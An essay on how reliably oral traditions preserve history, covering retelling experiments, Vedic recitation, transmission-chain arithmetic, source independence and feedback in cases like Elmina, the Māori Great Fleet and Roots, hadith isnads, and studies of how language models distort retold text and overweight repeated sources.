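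Bartlett gave examples but no rates, which later researchers have measured. For *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (2018), Breithaupt, Li and colleagues wrote three short stories about somebody with a problem, each with seven alternative endings that ranged from dull to bizarre. In one, a daughter who cannot face her mother goes swimming in a pond with her clothes on. Participants had at least 40 seconds to read a story and then typed it from memory for the next person. After three retellings, an average of 23.5% of the details remained across 285 chains. About half of the final versions kept the key event in full, and 31% had lost it altogether.

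The retellers were much better at preserving how surprising the story was. Other participants rated each version for surprise, and the ratings of the final versions closely followed those of the originals, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.93. Even among versions that had lost the key event, the correlation was above 0.4 for two of the three stories. People had apparently remembered that something odd happened and made up a new oddity to match. Similarly, Haudenosaunee tellers could have remembered that something astonishing won over the Senecas while changing what it was. Nobody has tested this over centuries, but the finding is a reason to be more confident that an event impressed people than that it happened as told.

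Dickinson and Drummond (2025), in *The impact of insufficient sleep on the serial reproduction of information*, ran a similar experiment with 155 young adults, who each retold six stories. On average, participants lost between 18% and 30% of the details in the version they had just read, depending on their sex and how much they had slept. Most groups kept the key event better than the details. Too little sleep made retelling worse, though less so for people who found the story interesting or surprising.

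Retellers also add things. In the 2024 study, Breithaupt and colleagues found that 55% to 60% of the concepts in each human retelling were new. One story began with a lonely old man who bores his neighbours with politics while his wife is away looking after a grandchild. By the third retelling, the wife prefers the grandchild's company because she and her husband fight over politics. No single reteller changed much, but the last version gives a reason for the wife's absence that is not in the original, and a historian who had only that version would probably find it convincing.

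In experiments, people also pass on bad news better than good and social information better than other kinds, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*. They favour details that fit stereotypes, though not always at first. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment in which the first two people in a chain repeated details that contradicted gender stereotypes, but later retellers dropped them. Using creation stories, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) found in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* that a speaker's prestigious accent affected what listeners recalled, though less than the content did.

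These experiments probably make human transmission look worse than it is. The participants read a stranger's story once, had no reason to care about it and never met anyone who could correct them. A village elder may have heard the flood story fifty times from a dozen people.

### Verse, exact repetition and trained keepers

Wording survives retelling better when people don't have to rely on memory alone. In *Memory in Oral Traditions* (1995), the psychologist David Rubin argued that meaning, imagery, rhyme and metre each rule out most of the words a singer might use next, and that together they may leave only one. In an experiment he ran with Wanda Wallace, people named the intended word 14% of the time when given only a clue to its meaning, such as "a mythical being", 19% of the time when given only a rhyme, such as "post", and 97% of the time when given both.

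The counting rhyme "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe" shows the limits of this protection. "Toe" has stayed because it rhymes with "moe", but the name of the creature caught by the toe doesn't have to rhyme with anything, and Americans replaced a racial slur there with "tiger" once they found it offensive. Social revision like that in Gonja can therefore also happen within a verse that otherwise seems fixed.

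Longer poems vary much more, even when singers deny it. In the 1930s, the Homer scholar Milman Parry and his student Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia. According to Lord's chapter *Singers*, in *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Sulejman Makić told them that he could repeat a song he had heard only once, provided he had heard it to the gusle, a one-stringed fiddle. Another singer, Đemo Zogić, said that he had learned a song from Makić and sang it word for word.

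When Lord compared the recordings, the two men told the same story in different lines. Lord did not think Zogić was lying, because for a singer who had never learned to think of a song as a text, "word for word" was an emphatic way of saying "the same". Lord wrote in *Songs and the Song* that a song differs with each singer and at each stage of a singer's career. In *Oral Traditional Lyric Poetry*, he noted variants even in eight-line songs, which one might expect singers to memorise exactly, and suggested that exact memorisation may not be the only way to pass on a song. If an elder tells a collector that the words have never changed, an AI system should report this as the elder's view. The elder's statement is good evidence that the community values accuracy, but weaker evidence that the words have stayed the same.

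Vedic reciters in India came much closer to what Zogić claimed. Poets composed the Rigveda's 1,028 hymns between about 1500 and 1000 BC. Teachers then passed them on by ear for many centuries before anyone wrote them down, and some still teach them this way. Pupils learn each hymn straight through and then in set patterns. If a line has the words a, b, c and d, one pattern runs ab, bc, cd, and a harder one runs ab, ba, ab, bc, cb, bc. The reversed words make no sense as a sentence, so a pupil cannot fill a gap by guessing from the meaning. A slip in one pattern will also clash with the others.

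Linguists can check how accurately reciters preserved the Vedas. The reciters kept a pitch accent that ordinary Sanskrit later lost. In the 1870s, the Danish linguist Karl Verner showed that the position of this accent explains puzzling consonants in Germanic languages, which the reciters could not have known about. But the method preserves only the words, so a perfectly preserved hymn about a battle is still one poet's account of it.

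Other communities have trained keepers or systems of checking without going that far. Te Rangi Hiroa said that in the Māori houses of learning a single wrong word risked supernatural punishment. Piddington replied that Christians have similar taboos against heresy, as well as written scriptures, and still disagree about doctrine. In Hamasén, in what is now Eritrea, families drilled their children in family history, and the scholar Johannes Kolmodin could check the traditions against written sources as far back as fifteen generations. According to the Long Now Foundation, the linguist Nicholas Reid describes Aboriginal Australian families in which children who learn a story from their parents must check its details with their grandparents. Such a system helps families correct mistakes early, but judging whether it can preserve a story for many thousands of years also requires geological evidence.

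### The arithmetic of a transmission chain

A transmission chain is the sequence of tellers through whom a report has passed. Suppose each teller keeps a certain detail with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The detail then survives ten tellers with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and forty tellers with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. At 25 years per teller, forty tellers span a thousand years.

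Now suppose that three people tell the story in each generation and settle disagreements by majority. If their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes the others' no more likely, the detail survives a generation whenever at least two of them have it right:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993

Over forty links, survival rises from 0.13 to about 0.75.

| Each link keeps a detail | 10 links | 40 links | 300 links |
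|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (a typical laboratory reteller) | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 99.3% (three tellers at 95%, voting) | 93% | 75% | 11% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 92% | 55% |

For a detail to have even odds of surviving 300 retellings, or about 7,500 years, each retelling must have about a 99.8% chance of preserving it. No reteller in laboratory studies comes close to that, but if three people correct one another at each step, each needs to be only about 97.2% accurate.

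Errors have to be corrected throughout the chain of retelling. If three families separately pass the story down through forty links and compare versions only at the end, the chance that at least two still have the detail is under 5%, which is lower than the chance that any given family has it. Regular public performance, where anyone can object, therefore preserves details far better than a late meeting of elders.

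A detail is also more likely to survive if it passes through fewer links. Liestøl pointed out that a grandparent who tells a grandchild skips a generation. One of his storytellers, Svein Hovden, lived until 1924 and had heard stories from a man born in 1777. If every link is from grandparent to grandchild, a thousand years takes twenty links instead of forty, and a detail with a 95% chance of surviving each retelling has a 36% chance of surviving them all, up from 13%.

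### Where the arithmetic misleads

Tellers preserve some details better than others, but the model uses the same survival rate for all of them. Suppose that half of a story's details are memorable and survive each link 99.9% of the time, while the other half survive 90% of the time. The average survival rate per link is still about 95%, but after forty links about 49% of the details remain instead of 13%, and nearly all of them are memorable. This may partly explain why, as *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* notes, laboratory stories degrade quickly while some folktales have stayed fairly stable for centuries or even millennia.

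Tellers' errors are often not independent. In Gonja, everyone had the same reason to forget the same two sons, and a vote among the elders would have confirmed the mistake. If each of the three tellers is still 95% faithful, but in one generation in a hundred all three make the same error, survival over forty links falls from 75% to 55%.

A more serious problem is that the model only lets tellers lose details. Real tellers also add them, so the details most likely to survive can be the least informative. Suppose that tellers who heard a stock episode, such as a curse, drop it 5% of the time, and that those who didn't hear it add it 5% of the time. After forty links, the episode appears in 50.7% of stories that originally had it and 49.3% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so a listener who hears the episode learns almost nothing about whether it was in the original. An odd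 place name may have only a 13% chance of surviving, but tellers are unlikely to invent it, so its presence is strong evidence that it was in the original.

Finally, the chain starts with the first teller rather than the event, so even perfect transmission may only preserve a rumour. A chain can also pick up new material along the way, such as from a schoolbook. A system should use the arithmetic to work out how accurately a tradition must have been passed on for a claim to hold, and then consider whether anything about its form, keepers or audience makes that accuracy believable.

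### Language models as retellers

A language model that summarises a tradition is retelling it, and researchers have tested models' retellings in the same way as people's. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took texts from five earlier studies of human retellers. They asked ChatGPT-3 to shorten each text, then to shorten its own summary, for three steps in all. ChatGPT favoured the same content as people had. In a product report, it kept warnings of danger at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements. It kept social information at a rate about 32 points higher than nonsocial information. Its preference for details that fit gender stereotypes was only about 6 points, but it appeared from the first step, whereas people had first favoured the details that didn't fit.

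In two invented creation myths, ChatGPT favoured negative, social and biologically strange details, such as beard hairs that turn into spiders. It also tended to choose the worse reading of ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her. The instructions asked for a shorter text, so the experiment mostly measured what ChatGPT omits.

Models make fewer changes than people once they have a short version. In the 2024 comparison, Breithaupt and colleagues found that ChatGPT condensed a story sharply the first time and then mostly repeated itself. Its version of the story about the lonely old man was more accurate than the human one, but it turned an excuse into a fact. In the original, the neighbours say they have work to do because they want to escape his talk of politics. ChatGPT wrote that they declined "due to work". A district officer's report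 could similarly record an elder's polite evasion as fact.

Over longer chains, a model's tendencies start to replace the features of the original. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran six models through chains of 50 steps, starting from 20 human-written texts. They measured tone, toxicity, reading difficulty and length rather than facts. In every combination of model and task, the texts moved towards a typical value, called an attractor. The pull was weakest when models were told to rephrase the text and strongest when they were told to continue it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested chains of translation, first between English and French or Thai and then among several languages. Information became more distorted as the chain went on, and faster when the chain mixed more languages and models. Many oral traditions have already passed through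 an interpreter before they reach a model.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026) is the closest counterpart to the chain arithmetic. They wrote a 195-word news article about a library renovation, marked 26 pieces of information in it, and passed it through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash in turn. Each copy had to share the important parts with the next. Most of the loss came in the first twenty steps, at close to 5% a step. If that rate had continued, less than one piece would have been left at the end. Instead the text settled at about 50 words, and an average of 8.8 pieces survived over 100 such chains, as one would expect if some details are much more likely to survive than others.

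The town's name survived in every chain, and the organisation's name in half. But hedged statements and people's claims had a half-life of one step, and quotations lasted little longer. In the original, a councilman who opposes the plan argues that the budget is likely to increase. A reader at the end of the chain would probably learn about the libraries and the money but not about his doubt. Asking the last model to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing. In the flood story, the village's name would be like the town's, and "according to an elder" would be like the words that disappear first. Readers in follow-up experiments found text from the end of such chains more credible than the originals, even though they recalled fewer facts from it.

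Models also change how certain a claim sounds. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored them for assertiveness from 0 to 10. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4 after repeated retelling. When Belem, Wu and colleagues asked models to rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports for *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), most models raised the stated certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Both results suggest that retelling by models tends to make a careful account of an oral tradition sound more certain, since such an account usually starts out tentative.

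Larger models also change how certain a claim sounds when they retell it. When Belem and colleagues asked for a news version of a scientific finding, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku, and the largest GPT-5.4 model did no better than the smallest. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered news versions from 64% to 42%. These instructions also made increases in certainty about as common as decreases, but being too doubtful about one tradition does not make up for being too sure of another. A system that retells a tradition several times in one conversation should therefore return to the earliest recorded wording each time, not its own last summary.

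## When several accounts count as several witnesses

A user who doubts the flood story may search for it and find it on five websites. If all five pages are based on the officer's three lines, they add no evidence, however different their wording. An AI system has to work out how many separate witnesses the pages rely on before it treats them as confirmation, and language models have done badly in tests of this.

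### What a second account is worth

Two accounts of an event are independent if neither derives from the other and they don't both derive from a third account. Two women who watched a flood from opposite banks are independent witnesses, but two cousins who learned the story from the same grandmother are not, even if they have never met.

Suppose the odds that a flood drove the village uphill are 1 to 4, a credence of 20%, and that an account of the flood is four times as likely if it happened as if it did not. One account raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent account raises them again:

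1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1

That is a credence of 80%. But if the second teller copied the first, the second account would exist whether or not there was a flood, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 50%. Five websites that copy one account also leave it at 50%, but a reader who mistook them for five independent witnesses would reach 99.6%.

Often nobody knows whether one teller copied another. Suppose an independent teller would report the flood 80% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it did not, and there is an even chance that the second teller repeated the first. The second account will then agree with the first 90% of the time if the flood happened (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 60% of the time if it did not (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the credence was 50% after the first account, the second raises it to 60%, whereas an account known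 to be independent would raise it to 80%. The even chance of copying removes two thirds of the increase.

| Chance that the second teller copied | Likelihood ratio of the second account | Credence after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 80% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Accounts that share a source can still be separate witnesses to what that source said. If two cousins know the same song about a river, their grandmother probably sang it. The cousins count as two witnesses to what she sang, but as only one witness to what the river did.

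Accounts from different tellers can also be wrong for the same reason. Two neighbouring villages that both want the old riverbank have the same motive to say they fled it. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for their accounts would then overstate the evidence, even if neither village had heard the other's story.

### Feedback on the Gold Coast

Historians call it feedback when written or broadcast material enters an oral tradition and a collector then records it as if it were old. David Henige described four cases in a 1973 article about the Fante towns on the coast of what is now Ghana. The British ruled there through local chiefs, which gave people a reason to invent traditions that supported a claim to office. According to Cinnamon's *Fieldwork, Orality, Text* (2011), Henige found that oral traditions had absorbed material from the Bible, the Qur'an, colonial records and scholarly books.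 The Bible matters most for flood stories, because missionaries taught the story of Noah almost everywhere.

In January 1482 a Portuguese fleet landed at Elmina, a town on the same coast, and its captain asked the local ruler for permission to build a permanent settlement. In the story people in Elmina told the anthropologist Bayo Holsey in 2001, King Kwamena Ansa told the captain to watch the waves, which reach the shore and go back, and said the Portuguese should likewise come, trade and go home. After many requests the king gave in, and the Portuguese built Elmina Castle.

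The town's account of Ansa may come from European histories rather than from a memory more than five centuries old. Holsey (2011) explains in *Watch the Waves of the Sea* that Henige found Ansa in local king lists only from the 1920s and 1930s. By then residents were reading European histories of the town to help them in the colonial courts, and European writers had mentioned Ansa since the early sixteenth century. A king list doesn't contain everything people remember, so stories about him could have survived outside the lists, but without an early recording that possibility should count for little.

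A claim affected by feedback can still be true. Encyclopaedia Africana's *Ansa, Kwamina* presents Ansa as the ruler who negotiated with the Portuguese, and the early European texts are reasonable evidence that he did. The story told in 2001 adds almost no further evidence, because it probably comes from those texts. If an AI system writes that both Portuguese records and local oral tradition attest to the meeting, it has counted one source twice.

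The story is much better evidence about Elmina today. *Literacy's Feedback on Historical Analysis Revisited* (Doortmont, Hanson and colleagues, 2011), an overview of research on feedback, reports Holsey's argument that residents have used Ansa to express nationalism, resist economic neglect and answer the town's association with the slave trade. Holsey adds that the written sources were also written with political aims.

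Other communities had also been reading about themselves before researchers arrived. By the time anthropologists began professional fieldwork in Gabon after the Second World War, officials, missionaries and Gabonese authors had already written up local villagers' history several times. Henige, in *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe* (2009), mentions Henry Tate, one of the anthropologist Franz Boas's main informants in British Columbia, who turned written traditions back into oral ones. Henige also points out that witnesses in Delgamuukw, a later land case in the same province, had access to published testimony from a royal commission that sat from 1913 to 1916, though this doesn't prove that any of them used it.

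One can also suspect feedback too readily. The historian Dierk Lange argued that West African states inherited important institutions from the ancient Near East, and Henige thought his method unsafe. Lange replied in *Islamic Feedback or Ancient Near Eastern Survivals?* (2008). If a West African tradition resembles a Near Eastern one, the likeness could be an ancient inheritance, or it could have arrived centuries later with Islamic learning. Both explanations predict the likeness, so more similarities will not decide between them. A version of the tradition dated to before the supposed borrowing would, and so would a copying mistake that the tradition shares with only one particular book.

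### The Great Fleet

Scholars can cause feedback by making scattered traditions agree. For a long time, New Zealanders learned that the explorer Kupe discovered their country in 925, that Toi followed in 1150, and that a Great Fleet of six or seven canoes brought the ancestors of the Māori in 1350. S. Percy Smith, a former Surveyor General who founded the Polynesian Society, fixed these dates in a 1910 book using Māori genealogies. Te Rangi Hiroa accepted the scheme, historians began their accounts of New Zealand with it, and hardly anyone questioned it in public for fifty years.

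The anthropologist David Simmons then looked for its sources in nineteenth-century manuscripts and in the speeches of learned elders. He reports in *The Great New Zealand Myth and the Traditions of the Maori* that he found only fragments. Several regions had traditions about Kupe, but their genealogies did not match Smith's. The story of how Toi came to New Zealand after a canoe race had only one source, the man who told it to Smith, and other learned men of his tribe did not mention it. Tribes knew their own founding canoes well, but none described six canoes leaving together from Raiatea, an island near Tahiti.

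Before Smith, each tribal area had its own house of learning, and people there would not tell another area's traditions. Simmons writes that anyone who asked about another tribe was told to "Go and ask them". This helped to keep the accounts independent, though not completely, because neighbouring tribes still intermarried and traded stories. Even so, if two such tribes had agreed about a fleet, their agreement would have been some evidence for it.

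Smith removed that advantage when he combined the tribes' traditions. The conflicts between them were among the best signs that the tribes had not copied one another. According to *Canoe traditions*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, Smith collected place names in Rarotonga and Tahiti in 1897, and the Māori scholar Hoani Te Whatahoro Jury supplied information about the canoes. Smith then "cut and pasted" several traditions into new ones, and he and Jury falsely credited much of the result to two respected experts of the previous century, Moihi Te Mātorohanga and Nēpia Pōhūhū. An older encyclopedia entry, which Te Ara republished in 2009, also traces the fleet story to attempts to systematise conflicting traditions.

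Such editing can produce agreement inside a single story. A 1976 newspaper article, *The fish of Maui*, suggests that Kupe sails home in the version Jury wrote down because people by then believed the later canoes had followed his sailing directions, so he had to go back and deliver them. If that is right, Kupe's voyage fits well with the later canoes because an editor assumed they were connected, and the fit is not evidence that they were.

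The text is still used on an education website of the Rangitāne people, which includes Te Matorohanga's *Kupe* (1913) among its traditional stories. The page lists Te Matorohanga as the teller, Jury as the recorder and Smith as the translator, so a careful reader can trace it. But a pupil who learns the story there may tell it to a collector forty years later without mentioning Smith's translation.

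Smith's failure is not a reason to doubt the tribes' own canoe traditions. Te Ara reports that historians now generally think people came from East Polynesia in different canoes at different times, beginning in the 1200s. That fits separate arrival stories better than a single fleet. An AI system should name the tribe that tells a canoe story, and avoid "Māori tradition says" when it means Smith's compilation.

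### Kunta Kinte in Juffure

In *Roots* (1976), the American writer Alex Haley traced his mother's family to Kunta Kinte, a young man whom slavers captured near the Gambia River in 1767. Haley's grandmother and great-aunts had told him about an African ancestor who was captured while chopping wood. In the Gambian village of Juffure, an elder named Kebba Kanji Fofana told Haley about a Kunta Kinte who went to chop wood and was never seen again. The two stories came from opposite sides of the Atlantic and seemed to confirm each other.

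But Haley says in the book that he had already told his family's story to a group of Gambians in the capital, who later found Fofana for him. Fofana could have heard it from them, directly or indirectly. Suppose that, if he had not heard it, he would have told of a lost woodcutter called Kunta 20% of the time if there had been one and 1% of the time if there had not. The likelihood ratio would be 20, which is strong evidence. If he had heard Haley's version first, he might have told the story 90% of the time in either case, and the ratio would be 1. The strength of his account as evidence therefore depends mostly on what he had heard before Haley arrived, which Haley's visit could not establish.

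The historian Donald Wright warned in *Uprooting Kunta Kinte* (1981) against depending on one well-informed person in this way. His own fieldwork makes Fofana's account look more surprising. In *The Effect of Alex Haley's Roots on How Gambians Remember* (2011), Wright recalls spending eight months in The Gambia from August 1974, hoping to learn how people remembered the slave trade. In Juffure and neighbouring Albreda, the best informants could do little more than point out ruins and mention "the Portuguese". Only three people anywhere told him anything beyond generalities.

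Wright found that the stories skipped from how villages and clans began to events after 1816, when the British settled near the river's mouth. This looks like Vansina's floating gap, and a capture in 1767 falls inside it. A specialist can know things that his neighbours do not, so Fofana's account isn't impossible. But feedback explains how such a detailed memory could turn up where almost nobody else had one.

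Far more people know the story now than did then. Haley wrote in *Researching The Unknown* (1973) that hundreds of universities, colleges and high schools were already teaching it, three years before *Roots* appeared. Doortmont and colleagues report that Wright's criticism had no effect on Gambian retellings, which keep making Kunta Kinte more important and adding to his story. Someone collecting the tradition in Juffure today could fill a book and still have no better evidence about 1767 than Haley had.

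### Naming every teller

Counting witnesses would be easier if each account came with a list of the people who had passed it on. Muslim scholars made such lists a regular part of hadith, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. A hadith consists of a text, called the matn, and a chain of named transmitters, called the isnad. One typical chain has six people between the collector and Muhammad, including a man who received the report from his father. Rabbis also named their sources, but Muslim scholars applied the practice to far more material.

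The chains of transmitters, or isnads, came later than the reports. Ibn Sirin, a scholar in Basra who died in 728, supposedly said that nobody asked for an isnad until a civil war broke out. People then demanded names so that they could reject reports from heretics. Many historians think he meant the war of 680 to 692, about half a century after Muhammad's death. Anyone who wanted a complete chain for an older report had to reconstruct its first links from memory or make them up.

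In the traditional Islamic view, scholars successfully used the chains to separate authentic reports from inauthentic ones. Nearly all modern academic specialists think forgery was more common than this view allows. In 1950 the historian Joseph Schacht argued that the chains, or isnads, "grew backwards". Once critics began to insist on unbroken chains back to the Prophet, people had more reason to repair chains that stopped short of him. If he was right, a report with a gap in its chain may be older than one with a perfect chain, because nobody has repaired the gap to meet the later standard.

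Schacht also drew attention to the common link, the earliest person on whom the chains for a report converge. Suppose six collectors name six different teachers, and all the teachers name the same man. The six versions may be good evidence of what he taught, but they amount to only one witness for anything before him.

Harald Motzki and Gregor Schoeler independently developed a way to test such a diagram, and both published it in 1996. It is called isnad-cum-matn analysis because it compares the chains with the wording. A historian using it

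1. gathers every known version of a report
2. draws the chains and marks where they meet
3. compares the texts in detail
4. checks whether differences in wording follow the branches of the diagram
5. if they do, tries to reconstruct the version that the common link taught.

The fourth step is the most important. If three pupils of one teacher share a phrase, and three pupils of another share a different phrase, the branches are probably real. Someone who copied a report from one branch and attached a false chain would tend to keep that branch's wording, so a historian may find a text whose wording belongs to one branch and whose chain belongs to another.

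Forgers had good reason to invent a chain that bypassed the common link and reached an earlier authority, because it made one report look like two. The historian G. H. A. Juynboll called this a "dive". Comparing texts can expose a careless dive, but a forger who also reworded the report is harder to catch. The common link may also be false. If several people each falsely credited a report to the same famous teacher, the diagram will converge on him even though he never taught it.

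The method also needs many versions of a report, and most hadith do not have enough. It can seldom date a report to within sixty years of the events described, and historians disagree about whether a common link invented his report or received it from someone else. Even if every link after him is genuine, the event may not have happened.

Historians can use the same reasoning where nobody kept formal chains of transmission. Suppose a 1955 mission history credits the village's flood story to "the old people", and a 1972 newspaper credits it to a chief. If both misspell the river's name exactly as the district officer did in 1930, both writers probably copied him, whichever sources they name. An AI system with a search tool can make this comparison in seconds. The comparison checks the stated sources, as the fourth step of the hadith method does.

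### How models respond to repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 language models choose between sources that contradict each other. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and came from four families (Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma). The researchers used 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, so the models couldn't already know the answers, and changed one fact at a time to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. For example, one table dates an event to November 10, 2023, while the other might date it to April 26, 2024.

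The researchers credited each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, named person or social media user. The model had to pick one of the two answers, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each. They ran every pair in both orders because many models favour an answer based on its position. A model's preference for a source is the change in probability when the labels are added. If a date has a 50% probability without labels and 65% when a registry supports it against a social media user, the preference for the registry is 15 percentage points.

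All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second, and people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either kind of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. By this ranking, models would prefer a district officer's report to the account of the elder he interviewed, whether or not that is fair.

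The models also tended not to leave a conflict open. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, although nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict.

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency, the most trusted type of source, against social media users, the least trusted. They added support for the social media version in three ways. The figures are averages across the models.

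| Support for the social media version | Shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |

When the social media table appeared twice, all the models switched to it, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared a single table, the models stayed with the government's version. They responded mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. They also preferred the repeated table when neither copy had a source. A careful reader would ignore the duplicate and give a second user at least some weight, though perhaps not much, since social media users often copy one another.

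People have a similar weakness. They rate a statement as more accurate if they have already seen or heard it once, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. But a person who sees the same table twice in a row will usually notice the repetition.

The researchers told the models to identify which sources supported each answer, judge their credibility and disregard simple repetition. These instructions moved the preferences only slightly back towards the original ranking, and in most cases did not restore it. A user who adds "don't count copies" to a question therefore can't rely on the model to comply.

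Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, worked much better. Schuster and colleagues kept a frozen copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, as a teacher and trained a second copy as its student. They minimised this quantity:

0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer a prompt containing a repeated table the way the teacher answers the same prompt without the repeat. The sources were newspapers and named people in training, and government agencies and social media users in the tests, so the student could not succeed by memorising types of source.

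Adding a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when the model compared a government source with an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When it compared the government source with social media users, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

This remedy taught the model to discount copies, but it may also have taught it to discount real second witnesses. After training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above a single table, an arrangement that had hardly affected any model. In the flood example, a real second witness should raise the credence from 50% to 80%. None of the experiments tested whether a model can give an independent account that much weight while ignoring a copy.

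The test was also artificial in ways that matter for oral tradition. The tables were in English, the rival answers were equally plausible, and the models could not reason step by step before answering. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the strongest current ones may do better. A program could have deleted the duplicates in the experiment, but copies of the officer's three lines on the web will differ in wording, length and language, so software that looks for identical text will miss them.

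### Text written by AI

Language models can also create feedback. Suppose a teacher in the village asks a chatbot about the flood while preparing a booklet for the school's centenary. The chatbot adds an unsourced detail, that a headman called Tomas led the people uphill. Parents read the booklet aloud, and ten years later a folklorist records a grandmother telling the story of Tomas. The folklorist publishes it, and a company trains a new model on the publication. The new model now has two apparent sources for Tomas, one written and one oral, but both come from the chatbot rather than from a witness.

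Small communities are especially exposed, because a few pages can make up most of what is online about them. The first step has been documented in the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia. Its administrator, Kenneth Wehr, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all its articles, an increasing number of them with machine translation. In 2025 Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close it. The main damage was to the language rather than to any tradition, but a model trained on those pages would have learned other programs' mistakes as if they were the community's usage.

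Models may also be poor judges of such text. Schuster and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tan and colleagues, which found that models tend to prefer text generated by a language model to text retrieved from elsewhere. They also cite a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that a Moscow-based network had inserted Russian propaganda into Western AI tools' answers. If organised repetition can distort answers about news, which many journalists cover, it should more easily distort answers about a village's history, which almost nobody will correct.

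Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of its pages, so an AI system with a search tool can look up when Tomas first appeared in an article and what source the editor gave. Henige was wrong about this in 2009 when he compared wikis with oral traditions because anyone can change either and only the latest version survives. For spoken accounts, the system has to rely on the date of the recording. A tape from 1975 may contain something from a schoolbook or a missionary's sermon, but it cannot contain anything from a chatbot. If Tomas appears only in recordings made after the booklet, the system should treat him as invented in the booklet until somebody finds an earlier trace of him.

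## Checking traditions against geology, archaeology and documents

Digging might settle whether there was a flood in the village, which collecting more versions of the story can't do, especially if some tellers have read the school booklet. If archaeologists found river silt over the old houses and a coin from the 1840s just beneath it, they would have evidence that no teller could have influenced.

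Researchers have checked accounts a few decades old, and traditions that may go back more than 10,000 years, against geology, archaeology or documents. Several of the younger accounts have matched the evidence well. The oldest are much harder to judge, because a story can fit the geology without being a memory of the event.

### Inuit accounts of Franklin's ships

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left England with 128 men and two ships, HMS Erebus and HMS Terror, to look for the Northwest Passage. None returned. Searchers later found a note on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in which officers recorded that the crews had abandoned both ships in the ice in April 1848. In 1879 an Inuk named Puhtoorak told an American search party that he had boarded a ship stuck in the ice far to the south, off the Adelaide Peninsula, and had seen a dead white man in a bunk. He said the ship had later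 sunk.

In 2014 a Canadian team found the Erebus off the Adelaide Peninsula. Inuit testimony had indicated only a general area, so the search took several expeditions, but nobody would have chosen that area from the note alone. Searchers found the Terror two years later in a bay on King William Island, after an Inuk crew member, Sammy Kogvik, described a mast-like pole he had once seen sticking out of the ice there.

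These accounts are oral history, so they show that witnesses can be right about events that documents don't cover, but not how long a tradition lasts. Outsiders can also badly misjudge witnesses. In 1854 the explorer John Rae relayed Inuit reports that some of the starving crew had turned to cannibalism. Charles Dickens rejected the reports, largely because he considered Inuit untrustworthy. In the 1990s researchers found cut marks on the crew's bones.

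### The Cascadia earthquake of 1700

The Cascadia subduction zone is a fault off the coast between Vancouver Island and northern California, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another. It has produced no sizable earthquake since Europeans settled the region, and geologists at first assumed it could not produce a great one. They changed their minds after finding "ghost forests" of dead cedars in estuaries, where the ground had suddenly dropped and let in salt water.

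Radiocarbon dating placed the trees' deaths between 1680 and 1720. Japanese records describe a tsunami in January 1700 that arrived without any local shaking, and from them scientists calculated that an earthquake had struck off North America at about nine in the evening on January 26. According to The Seattle Times' *Legends validate quake theory* (2002), tree rings then showed that cedars near the Copalis River in Washington had died between August 1699 and May 1700. Brian Atwater, a geologist on the project, said that if the trees had died in 1697 or 1703, his team would have doubted that the Japanese tsunami came from the North American earthquake.

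Native peoples along this coast had been telling stories of shaking and floods for generations. According to Hakai Magazine, the geoscientists Heaton and Snavely decided to treat a flood story of the Makah people as history and compare it with the local geology. *Dating the 1700 Cascadia Earthquake* (Ludwin, Dennis and colleagues, 2005) later mapped 40 stories from 32 independent sources. Nine contained enough information to estimate a date.

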